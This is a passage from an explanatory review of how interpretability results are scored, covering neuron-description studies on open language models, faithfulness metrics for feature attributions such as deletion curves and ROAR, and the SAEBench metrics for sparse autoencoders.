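### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested the idea more formally in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the neurons of each MLP layer are grouped into "experts", and a router picks a few experts to process each token.

The researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, chosen separately for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Few neurons therefore matter much for any one token, which reduces the work of describing the network. A neuron ablated for one token may still matter for another. The result doesn't show whether people can make sense of the remaining 7.8%.

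A 2.9% rise in loss is small on average, but it could be much larger on a few tokens. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss starts at 2.0 (a figure chosen for illustration), the rise is 0.058. Spread evenly, that would lower each correct token's probability by about 6%. If it all fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330. Those tokens might be the unusual cases that a safety researcher cares about.

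Tigges and colleagues traced which components drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, then grouped each neuron's activations by role into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for the overwhelming majority of the neuron's effect. The researchers note that this criterion differs from whether the texts share a topic. Two passages with nothing obvious in common can belong to one mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

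The paper includes random-direction baselines alongside this analysis, and these are the right comparison for neurons. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, like those produced by the rotation experiment. The modes are evidence of something special about neurons only if neurons have fewer or clearer modes than such mixtures. If random mixtures did equally well, the neatness would come from the grouping method.

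AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is impressive compared with the 50% expected from guessing on an even mixture, but random passages are easy to reject. It would be harder to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from similar ones that don't, such as stories about the *Titanic* from stories about other ships.

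A judge that is accurate on a balanced test can also be wrong about most of the passages it picks when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the passage activates the neuron. In 100,000 passages, it would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be correct.

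The researchers went beyond reporting a correlation and tested whether simulated activations could replace real ones. Ablating a neuron damages the network's predictions. Substituting activations that a model simulated from the neuron's description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This measure is better than correlation in that it weights errors by how much they affect the network. Correlation would also not detect a simulation that was consistently twice as strong as the real activations.

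But the 73% is a share of the loss that the best possible replacement could recover, not of the total increase caused by ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could recover 0.008 of that, recovering 73% would bring back 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The result also applies only when activations are high. The researchers found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd, so concentrating on these extremes is reasonable. But this leaves most of a neuron's activations undescribed, and many weak activations could matter together even where each one alone does not.

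Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only happened to match the passages the agents had already seen would be unlikely to produce such text. This shows that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, though not necessarily everything that does.

These five results make it hard to argue that neurons in this model are mostly unintelligible, which was the common view three years earlier. But none of them measures the share of neurons that can be described, and multiplying or averaging them would not give that share.

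### Do larger models get cleaner?

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In late November, the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss.

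In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the *number* they needed went up:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
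| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A larger model can therefore look cleaner by one measure but take more work to understand by the other. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 had a perfect description, explaining one token at this level of accuracy would involve 286,000 of them. This is a good reason not to treat sparsity as proof that a whole model is easy to follow. It doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, which inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested but plans to examine in a separate labelling study.

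The post also recalculates the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, which gives the headline figure of 7.8%, but they also kept every neuron in a "shared expert" that processes all tokens. Including those neurons raises the share to about 18%. (This matches a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 832/4,608 is 18%.) Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and lowers the share to 12%, so the model is still quite sparse, though less so than the headline figure suggests.

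Expert neurons look selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but this may be because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, which sorts data by similarity, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

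### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme reached conclusions closer to Goodfire's by looking at what neurons do instead of what makes them fire. When a neuron fires, it adds h × w to the residual stream, the running total that each layer passes on to the next. Here h is the neuron's activation and w is a fixed list of numbers specific to that neuron. Even a neuron that fires on a hundred different topics always adds a positive or negative multiple of the same w.

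*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when it fires does not mention "John", so someone could score that description by simulation or detection without learning how the neuron affects the output.

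Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it relies on a tool called the J-lens to interpret w. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. A description of one neuron therefore rarely describes how the model knows something. Combinations of neurons can be informative too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders.

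Good descriptions should help people pick neurons for a task. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons by their descriptions, their most activating passages and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This is probably the most practical evidence in the debate, because descriptions that only sounded right would not have helped to find useful neurons.

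### Which texts, and how much of the model?

All of these scores depend on the text used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has anticipated, so descriptions have to work on unusual inputs as well as ordinary documents. The writer suggests testing them on gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

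It also proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, a baseline that more studies should use. If a prompt is about the *Titanic*, learning that the *Titanic* neuron fired adds almost nothing, because a reader of the prompt would already have guessed it.

Established researchers had been sceptical of Cammarata's essay from the start. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about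 the state of the field.

These comments date from October, before Goodfire published its measurements, and the word "hunch" is now too harsh. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with any neuron scores. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are both rough judgements, but they could both be about right because they are shares of different things. A person could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a single answer. Cammarata concedes part of this, and told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

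## How is an explanation of a single prediction scored?

An attribution explains one prediction by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. It covers the whole network at once, without requiring a description of any neurons first. The main question is whether the attribution is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. Researchers usually test this by removing the parts with the highest scores and measuring how far the prediction falls.

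Suppose an image network gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a goldfish. An attribution method scores each pixel's contribution to that prediction, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. If the highest scores lie on the fish, the network probably recognised the fish. If they lie on the glass and gravel, it may have learned to recognise fish tanks instead.

For text, the parts are words. Suppose a network rates the film review "never dull, superb and brilliant" as 90% likely to be positive. An attribution might give "superb" 0.40, "brilliant" 0.35, "never" 0.15, "and" 0 and "dull" −0.10. The negative score means "dull" counted against the prediction.

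The common methods calculate their scores in quite different ways:

| Method | How it scores a part of the input |
|---|---|
| Saliency | Takes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the part's value changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Add random noise to the input several times and take the average (SmoothGrad) or variance (VarGrad) of the gradients |
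| Grad-CAM | Weights each activation map in a late layer by its average gradient, then adds up the maps |
| Occlusion, RISE | Cover parts of the image and record how the output changes |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input |
| SHAP | Averages the effect of adding the part over many combinations of the other parts (its Shapley value) |

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing that feature. Somani, Horsch and colleagues note in *Propagating Transparency* (2024) that the actual effect of changing a pixel also depends on how it interacts with other features.

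Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and judging them by appearance is as unreliable as it is with feature visualizations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a strange heatmap could mean that the explanation is bad or that it accurately reflects a bad network.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, that need no human judges. Deletion removes pixels in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the probability should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the probability curve. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

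With d parts to remove, and s(x) as the network's score for the predicted class on input x, the areas are:

- Deletion = (1/d) × Σ s(x with its top i parts replaced)
- Insertion = (1/d) × Σ s(x with everything except its top i parts replaced)

Both sums run over i from 1 to d. In practice, researchers often remove many pixels per step and join the points with straight lines. Here is what the goldfish prediction might look like:

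| Pixels removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.245 |

Each step covers 0.1 of the image, so the area under the attribution's curve is 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20) = 0.14, where each number in brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities. The area for random removal is 0.245. Lower is better, so the attribution does much better than chance. The 0.14 is hard to interpret without the random curve, because some networks' predicted probabilities fall quickly whatever is removed.

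Many researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) used this score to compare four methods on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers blacked out all 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. Starting with the least important produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order.

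| Method | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM, the researchers' own method, has the best combined score on these ImageNet photographs, but AGCAM is slightly better on deletion alone. Such splits are common. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps score better on deletion and spread-out ones score better on insertion, so a method can come first on one metric because of how sharp or spread out its heatmaps are.

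### Other definitions of a good explanation

Researchers who work with text often score a rationale, which is a set of words that supposedly explains the prediction. Two scores are standard:

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the rationale). Higher is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(the rationale alone). Lower is better, despite the name.

These can disagree even on a five-word review. Suppose the network gives the following probabilities when the full review scores 0.90:

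| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| "never" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"Superb" alone is enough to make the review positive, but removing it changes little because "brilliant" is still there. Removing "never" changes more, since the review then calls the film dull, but "never" alone gives no sign of whether the review is positive. "Never" therefore does better than "superb" on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency.

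Both scores use only the selected words, or the order of the attribution scores. Infidelity also uses their size. It changes the input at random and compares the drop in output that the attribution predicts with the drop that occurs:

Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attribution scores, I is the change subtracted from the input, and φ·I is the sum of their item-by-item products. The word "superb" has an attribution score of 0.40 in the example above, but removing it lowers the probability by only 0.02, so the squared error for that one change is 0.38², or 0.144. Doubling every attribution score would leave the deletion curve unchanged but make the infidelity much worse.

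*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Better measurement wouldn't fix this, because the three scores define faithfulness differently.

A further score, Max-Sensitivity, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly:

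Max-Sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ for any change δ of size r or less

The bars mean the overall size of the difference, and a lower score is better. A heatmap that changes completely when someone adds invisible noise to a photograph is hard to trust. But a method that produced the same heatmap for every photograph would score a perfect 0. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. The most stable method on the standard vision transformer was Attention Rollout, and its maps were nearly flat.

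Average sensitivity can also be misleading. When Nishankar and colleagues ran Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on 100 images, its mean sensitivity on that network was 18.1, but its median was 2.0 and its worst was 523. They tried only three random changes per image in the main benchmark, so the true maximum could well be higher than the reported one.

### Removal and retraining

A more basic problem with deletion is that the altered images are unlike the training data. The network may fail on a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey simply because the image is unfamiliar. The drop in probability therefore reflects both this unfamiliarity and the loss of useful information.

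Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the photographs and the original network couldn't use it.

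Their solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level until all the useless features were gone.

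On three datasets of real photographs, several popular methods did no better than removing random pixels, and often did worse. These were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals). They also did no better than an edge detector, which ignores the network. SmoothGrad did not improve them. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, were far better than random.

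Part of the failure comes from how the test treats negative scores. Squaring the scores made the basic methods slightly better than random, presumably because ranking by raw score puts strongly negative pixels last even when they matter a lot. Even with squaring, the result is poor for methods with full access to the network.

### Objections to retraining

ROAR can score a correct explanation badly because it tests new networks, while the attribution describes the old one. If the old network relied on a bird's beak, and the wings identify the species equally well, a new network trained without the beak will learn to use the wings, and accuracy will stay high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and recommend checking several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant information is gone.

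Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the network. In their example, the label depends only on feature 1, but the network may rely on either feature 1 or feature 2. An accurate map marks whichever feature the network relies on. A map that always marks feature 1 contains no information about the network, but it scores better because removing feature 1 always destroys the information about the label. So ROAR partly measures whether a map marks the features that are informative in the data.

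The shape of the removed area also strongly affects accuracy after retraining. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random, without using any knowledge of the network, and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed one solid rectangle. A new network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole.

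This suggests that blurring the heatmap is an easy way to cheat. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and it improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version designed to stop the mask's shape from leaking information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported some evidence of this, as smoothing one method's maps was enough to make it score about as well as the leading methods.

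The bias casts more doubt on ROAR's favorable results than on its unfavorable ones. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which did well, seem to remove whole objects, so random blocks would have been a fairer baseline for them than random pixels. Plain gradients did badly even against random pixels, which are a reasonable baseline for their scattered maps.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods, which was too many for ImageNet, so it used small images. Retraining a large language model this way is infeasible.

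### What should replace a removed pixel?

If researchers don't retrain the model, they still have to give the removed pixels some value. Black, grey, blur and noise are all common, and which explanation method scores best can depend on the one they use.

The correct ranking of pixels by importance can depend on the value used to replace them. In a linear model, replacing a pixel's value x with r lowers the output by w × (x − r), where w is the pixel's weight. Suppose pixel A has value 0.5 and weight 4, and pixel B has value 1.0 and weight 1.5. If black (r = 0) replaces them, the output falls by 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so a good attribution should rank A first. If dark grey (r = 0.4) replaces them, the output falls by 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so B should come first. Both rankings are correct, because a pixel's importance is defined only relative to a replacement value.

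Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this. For linear models with black as the replacement, the best possible deletion score goes to methods that rank pixels by weight times value, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion. If random noise is added to the pixels instead, the best order depends on the weights alone. (They conclude that saliency, which ranks by weight, is then optimal. But their noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, and the lowest curve comes from the reverse order. The winner still changes with the replacement.)

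In a comparison of more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, the deletion ranking depended heavily on which of 11 replacement values was used. Anyone who wants a particular method to rank first can probably find a replacement value that puts it there.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but worryingly, this is because insertion begins with a blank image and about 80% of the score comes from images that are unlike the network's training data, judging by its activations. A method does well if it quickly makes the image resemble the training data. For deletion, most of the score comes from fairly normal images. Subtracting one area from the other doesn't help, since Picard and colleagues found that rankings by the difference also changed with the replacement value.

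Filling the gap with realistic content from an image-generating model can give a correct attribution a bad score. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the attribution correctly marks the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow and the prediction stays the same, so the attribution scores badly.

One proposed method optimises a replacement image for each network so that the activations just before its last layer are zero. This removes information with less distortion than the usual choices, but scores are harder to compare between networks because each has a different replacement image. Until there is a better method, studies should at least report whether their ranking holds for several replacement values.

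*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly, so, as with compositional explanations of neurons, the score is no longer an independent test. The paper sensibly reports other measures too, including the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary network, so researchers often compare attributions with the location of the object in the image instead. The Pointing Game, for example, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object or inside a box drawn around it.

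The Pointing Game is too easy. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the boxes were so large that a random point landed inside 61% of the time, and Grad-CAM scored 100% on three networks. When the researchers instead measured how much of the heatmap's total lay within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's scores on those networks fell to between 51% and 60%, compared with 18% for a random map. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, which does not depend on the image, also scores close to the maximum on the Pointing Game when objects are large and central.

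The pointing game also assumes that the network uses the object to make its prediction. A faithful heatmap for the husky network would highlight the snow and be scored as a miss.

Researchers can avoid this by building the answer into the data, as Hooker and colleagues did with their four informative features. FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI do the same with computer-generated images, and other researchers plant a shortcut to see whether an attribution reveals it. These are the most convincing tests of attributions, but a network may ignore the feature that the designers meant it to use, so they have to check that it doesn't. Success on simple artificial pictures also may not carry over to photographs or hospital records. *HiLRP* describes the existing datasets as narrow and mainly aimed at convolutional networks.

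### Quantus, MetaQuantus and noisy scores

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications, sorted their metrics into 41 groups, and found no agreed standard. Quantus, an open-source toolkit, at least gives researchers shared code. The review lists 27 Quantus metrics in six categories: faithfulness, robustness to small changes, localization, complexity, formal axioms, and randomization, which checks whether an explanation changes when someone scrambles the network's weights.

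Computing a metric with shared code doesn't guarantee a useful score. Nishankar and colleagues used Quantus to compute Faithfulness Correlation, which changes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the network's output with the sum of those pixels' attribution scores. The averages for all methods and networks were close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

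The settings probably explain much of this. Each change affected only 224 pixels, under 0.5% of the image, so the output would barely change. Each image also got 20 changes instead of the default 100. With 20 points and no real relationship, correlations vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The observed spread between images was 0.22 to 0.25, so the score for a single image was close to pure noise. *HiLRP* attributes the problem to the robustness of modern vision transformers, which often keep their prediction when part of the image is masked. That may be part of it, but removing patches until none were left did separate the methods in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, so the problem isn't with removal in general.

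MetaQuantus, which the team behind Quantus published in 2023, tests whether a metric's scores stay steady under slight noise and change when the disturbance is large enough to matter. A metric should pass this test before people use it to rank explanation methods. But Shanklin and colleagues treat what to measure as a separate question that has to come first. They cite Tomsett and colleagues, who borrowed reliability tests from psychology and found that metrics for image attributions do not all measure the same kind of faithfulness.

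In the Nishankar benchmark, three kinds of metric separated the methods clearly. SmoothGrad did best on the Pointing Game, RISE on stability, and LIME on how concentrated its maps were. LIME's maps look concentrated partly because it scores large patches instead of pixels. LIME was one of the two methods that did significantly worse than RISE on stability.

### Which methods do well now?

An explanation method that works on one network may fail on another. Nishankar and colleagues used the Pointing Game to rank methods on each of eight networks, and the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. Grad-CAM scored 98% on a ResNet-50 but 55% on a version of EfficientViT, which is below the score for random points. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation but spreads information across the whole image, so the activation maps that Grad-CAM relies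 on no longer show where things are. Grad-CAM is still a reasonable first choice on many image networks because it takes about 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 seconds for occlusion.

*HiLRP* compared 14 methods on 10 networks and concluded that only its own method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. That method scored 97% on the Pointing Game, while Grad-CAM scored 55%. One of the paper's main criteria is that the attribution scores add up to the network's output, which its method guarantees by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that methods built to satisfy a similar criterion "pass trivially". The HiLRP method's agreement with separately estimated Shapley values is better evidence.

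The results for medical records are more encouraging. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested six methods on three networks and three tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die. They multiplied comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency) and compared each method with random scores:

| Method | Cases in which it beat random scores |
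|---|---|
| Chefer (gradient-weighted attention) | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Chefer's method works only on networks with attention, so it was tested in six cases. It beat Integrated Gradients in four of them and ran about 15 times faster. A method with a 50% chance of winning each comparison would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time, so the results for LIME and DeepLIFT are weak evidence that they work. SHAP did well but is slow. Fan and colleagues estimate that using it to explain all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours.

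Integrated Gradients beat random scores in every case in Fan and colleagues' tests but failed to do so under ROAR. The findings are compatible because those tests did not involve retraining, and Hooker and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients looked effective until they retrained. Hospital records also have fewer near-duplicate neighbours that can fill in for a missing value than photographs do.

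The right score also depends on what people need the explanation for. American lenders must state the principal reasons when they refuse someone credit. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure, which ranks possible reasons by their average contribution to the model's score. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the factors that would have changed the decision, and comprehensiveness comes closer to measuring this than sufficiency does. A lender could pick reasons that score well on sufficiency, and the applicant could fix all of them and still be refused.

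## How are learned features scored, and how reliable are the scores?

An attribution shows which parts of an input mattered, but not what the network computed from them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers turned to when neurons seemed polysemantic, are the best-known attempt to break that computation into readable pieces. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. SAEs have had a standard benchmark since 2025, but it is less reliable than its users assumed. Chanin (2026) audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised researchers to stop using two of its metrics.

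### Training an SAE

The encoder half of an SAE turns a layer's activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E). The Ws and bs are the SAE's own weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training lowers this loss:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

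The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which multiplies the sum of the feature strengths by a number λ that sets how much sparsity counts.

Reconstruction alone does not determine which features are active. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1, 0) could be the first feature at strength 1, or the first at strength 2 plus the other two at strength 1 each, because the other two sum to (−1, 0). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the one with a single feature and 4λ for the one with all three, so training favours the single feature. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, either k for each token (TopK) or an average of k per token across a batch (BatchTopK).

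The simpler account of a language model's features is not always the true one, and nobody can check because nobody has a list of the features the model really uses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token. It could do this by storing each activation as its own dictionary entry, without explaining anything about the model.

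Paulo and Belrose, whose work Chanin cites, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the spaces the features span together mostly recur, even when the individual features don't.

### Loss recovered

The usual score for reconstruction is loss recovered. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's real activations and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token:

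Loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's original loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the score is (3.2 − 10.0)/(3.0 − 10.0), or 0.97.

Zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any decent reconstruction will score well by comparison. The score in this example looks nearly perfect even though the loss rose by 6.7%, more than twice the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted when they ablated weak neurons. The metric also cannot rank designs that all reach its maximum. In *C²R* (2026), which tested a new way to train SAEs, every design except one recovered all of the loss.

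### The eight metrics in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most new SAE designs were competing on reconstruction at a given sparsity, and it was unclear whether that mattered in practice. It has eight metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Whether a judge model can use a feature's description to pick the texts on which it fires |
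| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Whether other features take over part of a feature's job |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features takes a bias out of a classifier |
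| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's features leaves other classes alone |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and nothing else |

**Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of a few features. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a nurse. For each task, researchers average every feature's activation over each text, find the k features whose averages differ most between "yes" and "no" texts, and train a probe on those features alone. If the probe does well with k = 1, a single feature tracks the concept.

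**Feature absorption** is a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. Every "snake" token starts with S, so a "starts with S" feature is redundant when a "snake" feature fires. The penalty is lower if the "snake" feature also carries the first-letter information and the "starts with S" feature stays off. The "starts with S" feature might then fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. This is hard to spot by looking at examples where the feature fires, because those words all start with S.

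To measure absorption, researchers train a probe for each first letter and treat its direction as the correct one. They then compare how much the main features for that letter contribute in that direction with how much other features contribute:

Absorption = (contribution of other features) / (contribution of other features + contribution of main features)

If the "starts with S" feature contributes 1 on the word "snake" and the "snake" feature contributes 3, absorption is 0.75. SAEBench averages this over all tokens the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so higher is better. Its default settings count any other feature with a positive contribution, however small. A bad score could therefore come from many tiny contributions adding up or from one clear case of absorption.

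**RAVEL** tests whether researchers can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still outputs French as the language spoken there. They learn which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", put the edited activations back into the model, and check its answers. The score averages how often the intended fact changes (cause) and how often the others stay the same (isolation).

**SCR** starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contains only male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender to guess the profession. Researchers remove the features most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set:

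SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removing ten features raises accuracy from 65% to 74%, and an unbiased classifier gets 95%, the score is 9/30, or 0.30.

**TPP** applies a similar test to several classes. If removing the features for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 12 points and lowers the accuracy of the other professions' probes by 2 points on average, the score is 0.10.

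### Better reconstruction does not mean better features

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had between about 4,000 and 65,000 features. One of the designs, Matryoshka, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations by itself. At the usual levels of sparsity on Gemma, it did best on five of the eight metrics, although the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better.

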